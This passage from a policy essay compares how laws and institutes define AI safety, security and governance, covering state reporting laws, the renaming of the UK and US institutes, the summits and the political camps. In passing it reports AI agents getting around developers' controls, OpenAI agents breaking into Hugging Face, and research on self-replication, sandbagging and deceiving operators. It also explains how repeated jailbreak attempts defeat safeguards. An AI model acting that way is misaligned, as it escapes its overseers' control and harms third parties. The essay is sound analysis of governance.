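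California may soon lower its threshold. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asks for advice on reporting loss-of-control events, and its reasons include apparent attempts by AI agents to defeat their developers' security measures. LawAI's proposal would require reports of any autonomous cyberattack by a model, and of any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. This would probably cover the Medicare case. It would also base reporting on events that engineers can observe instead of a difficult prediction about catastrophe, which shows how a narrow technical term can improve a governance rule.

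### When "security" covers safety

The boundary between safety and security also matters in law. In March 2026, the US Department of Defense used a 2018 procurement law to remove Anthropic from its supply chain. The department had wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow the model's use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

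The law allows agencies to exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", meaning the risk that any person may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or deny its use. The majority of a federal appeals court panel read "manipulate" in its ordinary sense of operating or controlling something skilfully. They decided that the law doesn't require bad intentions, and upheld one such exclusion.

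An essay on LawAI's website sides with Anthropic, arguing that Congress was worried about hostile and secret interference, such as hidden access for foreign intelligence services. An earlier House bill referred to "a malicious actor", which the final law changed to "any person". The essay warns that on the majority's reading, a software company could become a security risk by ending updates for an old product. The majority could respond that agencies must also find the risk significant and the exclusion necessary for national security. Another federal court read an older definition of the same term as requiring a bad motive. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

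The case shows that a restriction can be a safety measure to the company that wrote it and a security risk to the customer. Using one term for both would not necessarily have helped, because a broad category of "AI safety and security" could have made it harder to explain why a publicly announced limit on a product is different from sabotage.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The word appears in the title of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. In that title, safety is the thing that people govern, which doesn't imply that safety and governance are the same kind of work.

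The 2024 version of the framework still distinguishes risks that come from the technology itself, such as flaws in models and data, from those that come from its use. It also describes technical and governance measures in separate chapters. The framework is guidance and has no fines of its own, so it can cover everything from data leaks to AI escaping human control without deciding exactly which event breaks a rule. A regulator who turned it into a reporting law would have to make many of the choices that California did.

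### Harms without an incident

Gradual disempowerment falls almost entirely outside the three state laws. To count under these laws, harm has to come from a single incident. A thousand unrelated incidents that each cost $5 million would do $5 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold. The harm also has to involve one of the three kinds of dangerous behaviour, but people could slowly lose influence to AI systems that always obey their owners.

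The definitions also exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government. If a federal agency legally handed more and more decisions to AI until its staff could no longer overrule the results, this would not count as a catastrophic risk. LawAI's proposals for California wouldn't change that. They would add near misses and regular risk reports, but these mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates AI research.

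The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader. It includes negative effects on "society as a whole", and these don't have to come from one event. A developer could therefore examine whether governments were becoming dependent on its model. But the Act covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, and much of gradual disempowerment might come from thousands of organisations using ordinary ones. None of the four risks that the code singles out matches gradual disempowerment, although harmful manipulation overlaps with its effects on culture. The duty to report serious incidents would also be of little use when disempowerment happens without one.

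China's revised framework comes closer, since it lists effects on employment and people's dependence on humanlike AI as concerns, as well as loss of human control. But it sets no threshold at which a slow change becomes unacceptable.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. An office that handles emergencies is badly placed to judge whether citizens still have enough say in how their country is run. Tax law, employment law and rules on which decisions officials may delegate are probably better tools, and none of them needs to define AI safety. But a government with a law on "catastrophic AI risk" may wrongly assume that it has dealt with every way AI could cause a catastrophe.

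### What federal pre-emption would replace

Congress could override the state laws, a step called pre-emption. That possibility makes definitions especially important, because the wording of a federal law would determine which state rules stay in force.

As of early October 2026, the three state laws have no federal equivalent. The Trump administration wants one national law instead of many state ones, and the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's separate standard as in tension with that aim. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws except in some areas, including child safety. That exception draws a line by type of harm, as the state laws do.

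State leaders have cited the lack of a federal law to justify passing their own. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of almost 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. According to the policy writer Leicht in *The Flood*, the draft would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and give more money to the federal centre that tests AI models. In return, states would lose many of their laws on AI development.

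Leicht liked the draft and thought the safety gains would be real, although he didn't expect it to pass. Several prominent safety groups rejected it because of pre-emption. Leicht and the groups disagree partly about timing, since the groups expect a better offer later. But the trade of state rules for federal ones also depends on how broadly the law defines "AI development". Under a narrow definition, it might replace only state rules on frontier models, which the draft would largely reproduce. A broad definition could also remove state privacy or discrimination rules that affect how developers train models, and the federal safety rules would not replace those.

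States have faced the same choice in deciding what cities may regulate. California's SB 53 blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but a city could still try to regulate the same companies over bias. The Senate version of Illinois's SB 315 reserved all regulation of frontier models for the state. Under that wording, a similar bias rule in Chicago would be much harder to defend.

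A federal law could also replace some state duties without pre-empting state law. California and New York may let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois allows a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. If Congress passed a strict reporting rule without audits, developers might be able to follow it in California and New York, but they would still have to follow state law in Illinois.

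## What the label changes for public institutes and political support

Regulators can't judge whether a developer's safety framework is good unless someone can test the developer's models. The UK and the US each set up a public body for this in November 2023 and called it an AI safety institute. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the name. These renamings are probably the closest thing to an experiment on what the label does, but a poor one, because both countries had changed governments in between. The renamings were also mostly about safety versus security, and to some extent safety versus ethics, and neither government was trying to separate safety from governance.

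### What the UK institute dropped

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives four priorities for testing:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could help criminals or hostile states, for example in hacking or biology
- societal impacts, such as biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- system safety and security, including how easily people can break a model's safeguards
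- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been one of the institute's original topics, but freedom of speech had not. Kyle also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as making child sexual abuse images with AI.

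Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its team had always had. This is hard to reconcile with the founding document's section on bias. But the team had started to narrow its agenda under the old name. In its published approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute said it had prioritised the areas where it could add most value, and it listed misuse first.

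The government continued to support work on bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects that tackle bias and discrimination. But the move may still delay research on fairness, because the institute examines some models before companies release them, while people who study fairness elsewhere may have to wait until afterwards.

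Loss of control remained on the institute's agenda. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and the institute later published the results on self-replication and sandbagging described earlier. It also ran large studies of how AI systems influence people, a topic that belonged under "societal impacts" in 2023. Bias and discrimination are therefore the only topics the institute clearly dropped. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without using the word "safety" or "security".

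The body had already had two other names in 2023, the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* describes the body's purpose as the same throughout.

### What happened to the US institute

The US AI Safety Institute's original remit covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and the tasks he listed for the center don't mention individual rights.

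| | UK institute | US institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped in 2025 | Bias and discrimination | Individual rights, at least from the list of tasks |
| Kept | Tests for weapons, cyberattacks, weak safeguards and loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers, security guidelines and tests for national-security risks |
| Added | A team on fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime | Comparing American and foreign systems, looking for hidden backdoors and resisting foreign regulation |
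| Budget | About $80 million a year in 2026 | $10 million in 2024 and $10 million a year in 2026 |
| Published tests | Continued | Continued for about a year, then stopped |

Many people saw more continuity than change. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the main role as "more or less the same", and MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, welcomed the survival of the core mission. This seems right about the testing, but the task of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments is different, because it gives a technical body a side in a policy dispute. If the centre found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the result to support rules that the centre is supposed to oppose.

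Lutnick also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This might keep its staff away from speculation, but it might also mean that they take up a new risk only after the first accident. In June 2025 an official could reasonably have doubted that loss of control was demonstrable, but that doubt became much harder to defend after hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later.

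### Was it the name or the government?

Some changes in the US came before the institute was renamed. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites an earlier Wired report that staff had instructions to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they tested. The institute still had "safety" in its name then, but Donald Trump was already president and had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

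Other changes came much later. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Some colleagues thought Cairncross also wanted more say over testing. The story relies on unnamed sources, but AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported in November that the centre had still not resumed publication.

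The centre had also lost two directors. The White House asked the first to resign within days of his appointment in April 2026, which some officials attributed to its feud with Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason for his departure.

The word "standards" seems unlikely to have caused any of this. The centre has the same $10 million budget that the institute had in 2024, and it kept publishing under its new name until security officials gained influence over it. AP mentions departures, but there seem to be no official staff figures from before and after the renaming.

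The change of government explains less of the name change in the UK. Labour kept the old name for seven months, then dropped it three days after an international summit in Paris where the US had argued for growth over safety rules. Kyle may have wanted a name that the US government would prefer, or one that suited his own plans for growth. The UK institute still has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

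A purer test of a label came in September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of AI. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its tests covered the same technology as before. But the new label could still change the law later, because the order also asks officials to propose a new legal definition, within 60 days according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

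The new word also makes arguments harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that is much more capable than people, which Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban permanently. The executive branch uses the word so broadly that it includes spam filters.

### Where security ends and safety begins

After the UK renamed its institute, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) collected specialists' definitions. They agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, such as hackers, data theft and poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. They disagreed about safety, which some used to mean reliability, such as a self-driving car stopping at red lights. Others included biased decisions, deepfakes and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

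Kyle used "security" differently. His institute mainly studies how to protect the country from people who misuse AI. A company could protect its model perfectly from theft and still let any customer get bomb-making advice from it. Someone who supports "AI security" may therefore want better protection for data centres, limits on what models will do, or both.

The usual way to tell safety from security is to ask whether there is an attacker. This works for a car that misses a red light and for a thief who copies a model's weights. It doesn't work well for jailbreaks, where the attacker writes the prompt but the model's training determines whether it succeeds. The Hugging Face break-in is even harder to classify because it was both kinds of problem. Hugging Face had a security breach and had to remove the intruders and fix the vulnerabilities, while OpenAI had a safety problem and had to find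 out why its own agents had attacked another company. A team that did only one of these jobs would have left the other problem unfixed.

Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that people shouldn't casually sort problems into a bias side and a content side. One of his examples of safety was keeping nuclear secrets out of models, which most governments would call security. He sells security products, so he may have an interest in a wide definition. But Axios reports that people who test models by attacking them have been including safety problems in that work for some time.

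The distinction is still useful because it affects how people interpret a test result. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests. Someone who makes one such request by accident has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. An attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one. Security engineers are trained to think about the attacker, and safety researchers need the same habit when they test safeguards, which they can learn without moving to a different institute.

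### Keeping evidence apart from policy

The closest official equivalent to the split between safety and governance is the one between collecting evidence and deciding what to do about it. Ministers built this division into the UK institute's founding document, which states that the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system "safe" and has no responsibility for release decisions. They also wanted it to develop tools for governance, such as ways to check that a developer is complying with the rules, so its staff do technical AI governance but leave the governing to others.

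The International AI Safety Report follows a stricter version of the rule. Under its founding terms, it summarises existing research and makes no policy or regulatory recommendations. Countries at the first AI summit agreed to commission it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and a secretariat at the UK institute.

The UN General Assembly chose a similar arrangement in August 2025, when it created two bodies. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write a yearly report meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They present the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do.

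Separating safety findings from policy decisions lets governments that disagree about regulation accept the same facts. A country that opposes licensing can endorse a finding that models have become better at hacking, because the finding doesn't commit it to a law. Scientists also don't have to bargain over every sentence that might become a rule. The main drawback is that a report can describe a danger well without making anyone responsible for responding to it.

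A ban on recommendations doesn't make a report neutral. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, but it concentrates on active loss of control, so a minister who relied on it would probably prepare for that before passive loss of control.

The EU's AI Office is both a tester and an enforcer, with powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies that break the rules. The UK institute depends much more on companies' goodwill, and Politico reported in April 2024 that many developers had not given testers early access to their best models. But a company has good reason to be open with testers who can't punish it, and to tell an enforcer only what the law requires. Officials who have defended a rule in public may also be slow to admit that the test behind it is weak.

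The US centre is moving towards another combination, in which policymakers supervise the people who test models. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told AP that the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics feared that officials might alter or hold back the centre's findings to please technology companies.

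As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether the critics are right. Suppose it tests ten models and finds serious problems in three. A hospital choosing a model could avoid those three if the centre published all its results, but would learn nothing if it published none. If officials released only the good results, all the published models would look safe.

AP compares this with car safety. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. So one agency can both test and set rules while being open about its evidence. Publishing the results may matter more than whether testers and rule-makers work for the same agency.

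### How the summits widened

The word "safety" also disappeared from the international AI summits.

| Place and date | Title | Main themes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from the most advanced models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance |
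| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | People, planet and progress |

The change was a little smaller than the titles suggest, because the Bletchley declaration was already broad enough for Tasioulas to complain about it. Still, the later organisers gave safety a smaller share of a longer agenda. In Paris the US and the UK refused to sign the final declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. US Vice President JD Vance wanted policies that favoured growth, while the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

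In Seoul, governments agreed to form an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that also drops the word "safety" but describes a narrower job.

Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, proposes keeping the big AI summits and adding smaller groups that each deal with one subject. Hung, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, uses "AI safety" very broadly, to include extinction, inequality and privacy. He thinks people at the summits often talk past each other because they have different risks in mind, and that a growing agenda makes this worse. He would still keep the summits because they bring in governments, companies, researchers and the public. The smaller groups could meet in parallel at a summit or separately, for example at a conference on fair algorithms or on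 privacy rules for training data, and would then report their conclusions to the larger meeting.

Hung wants each small group to include officials, engineers, companies and campaigners, so he is dividing the work by risk rather than by profession. A group on loss of control would need people who can test models and people who can draft an agreement. This fits the case for using precise terms without creating separate fields.

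He offers no evidence that small groups reach agreement sooner, and he accepts that many parallel meetings could require more people than are available. A country that sends three people to a summit with eight groups can attend at most three at a time, and this would affect poorer countries most. Some risks would also be hard to assign to one group. Gradual disempowerment involves jobs, culture and the state, so three groups could each assume that another was dealing with it.

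### Does a broad label invite attack?

Some people who want a narrow label argue that if "AI safety" covers both extinction and bias, politicians who dislike work on bias will turn against all of it, including tests for biological weapons that they would otherwise support.

Some evidence supports this. In February 2025, Sestito worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as had happened with social media. Four months later, Lutnick complained about censorship when he announced the end of the US AI Safety Institute, while the White House was also attacking "woke AI". In the UK, Kyle promised more work on weapons and crime and ruled out work on bias and free speech in the same announcement. Both governments seem to have thought the testing was easier to defend without these topics.

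But narrower concerns have also drawn attacks. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech announcing the UK institute's new name, rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", which sounds aimed much more at people who fear extinction than at people who study hiring software. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build superintelligence. The US Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", in a dispute that had nothing to do with bias.

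Renaming the US centre didn't protect it from political interference either. The label probably affects the words opponents use to attack an institute, but we can't tell from these two institutes whether it affects how much support one gets. Finding out would take something like a survey experiment in which people read the same list of tasks under different names.

The public doesn't seem to be put off by the word "safety". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* cites a poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety was more important than having frontier models. Some may have been thinking of extinction and others of children using chatbots. If so, the broad label is popular partly because people can read their own worries into it, and some of that support might disappear once a government chose a particular rule.

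A commentator in The Jakarta Post argues that governments become more willing to restrict a technology, even at some economic cost, once they see it as a matter of national security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that the same framing encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The US centre's silence since June 2026 supports his concern about secrecy. But the UK institute has "security" in its name and has continued to publish, so the secrecy probably has more to do with who controls the US centre than with the word.

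### Do separate camps weaken each other?

Arnold and Toner feared that "doomers" and "ethicists" would defeat each other while companies avoided regulation. Ethicists often complain that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't make them less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

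This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. But ethics researchers are often concerned about money and political attention, which are more limited. If a parliamentary committee has only ten days for hearings, for example, a day spent on one issue leaves less time for others. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

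The UK renaming shows how one concern can displace another inside an institution. Kyle took bias off the institute's agenda so that it could concentrate on "the most serious risks". But he was making room for work on weapons and crime, so people who talk about extinction are probably not to blame.

By September 2026 the debate had more than two camps, and Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes six. Accelerationists and the "tech right" want AI companies to move faster with little regulation. The populist right worries about jobs, children and the power of technology companies. "Safetyists" warn of catastrophe and campaign for rules. Effective altruists share many of their fears but, in this account, mostly provide the money. AI ethicists focus on present harms, and people who see AI as a normal technology reject both utopian and catastrophic predictions.

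These categories are rough. The guide puts Eliezer Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, although he fits its description of a safetyist because he is a researcher and campaigner. OpenAI doesn't fit in any single camp. Its president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed calls to slow development. The company has also asked the government to strengthen the US testing centre.

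The guide sorts people into six camps by what they fear and how far they would restrict AI. None of the camps consists of technical researchers or of governance researchers, and the safetyists include both people who do research and people who call for regulation. This is one journalistic summary, but it suggests that the boundary between safety and governance plays little part in public politics.

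People in different camps can also work together without agreeing on a name. In September 2026 Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both argued for government oversight and major restrictions on AI at a conference in Washington. Their reasons overlapped only in part, and their plans even less. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and an end to China's access to American AI technology. They disagree about how to deal with China, and a shared label wouldn't help them resolve that.
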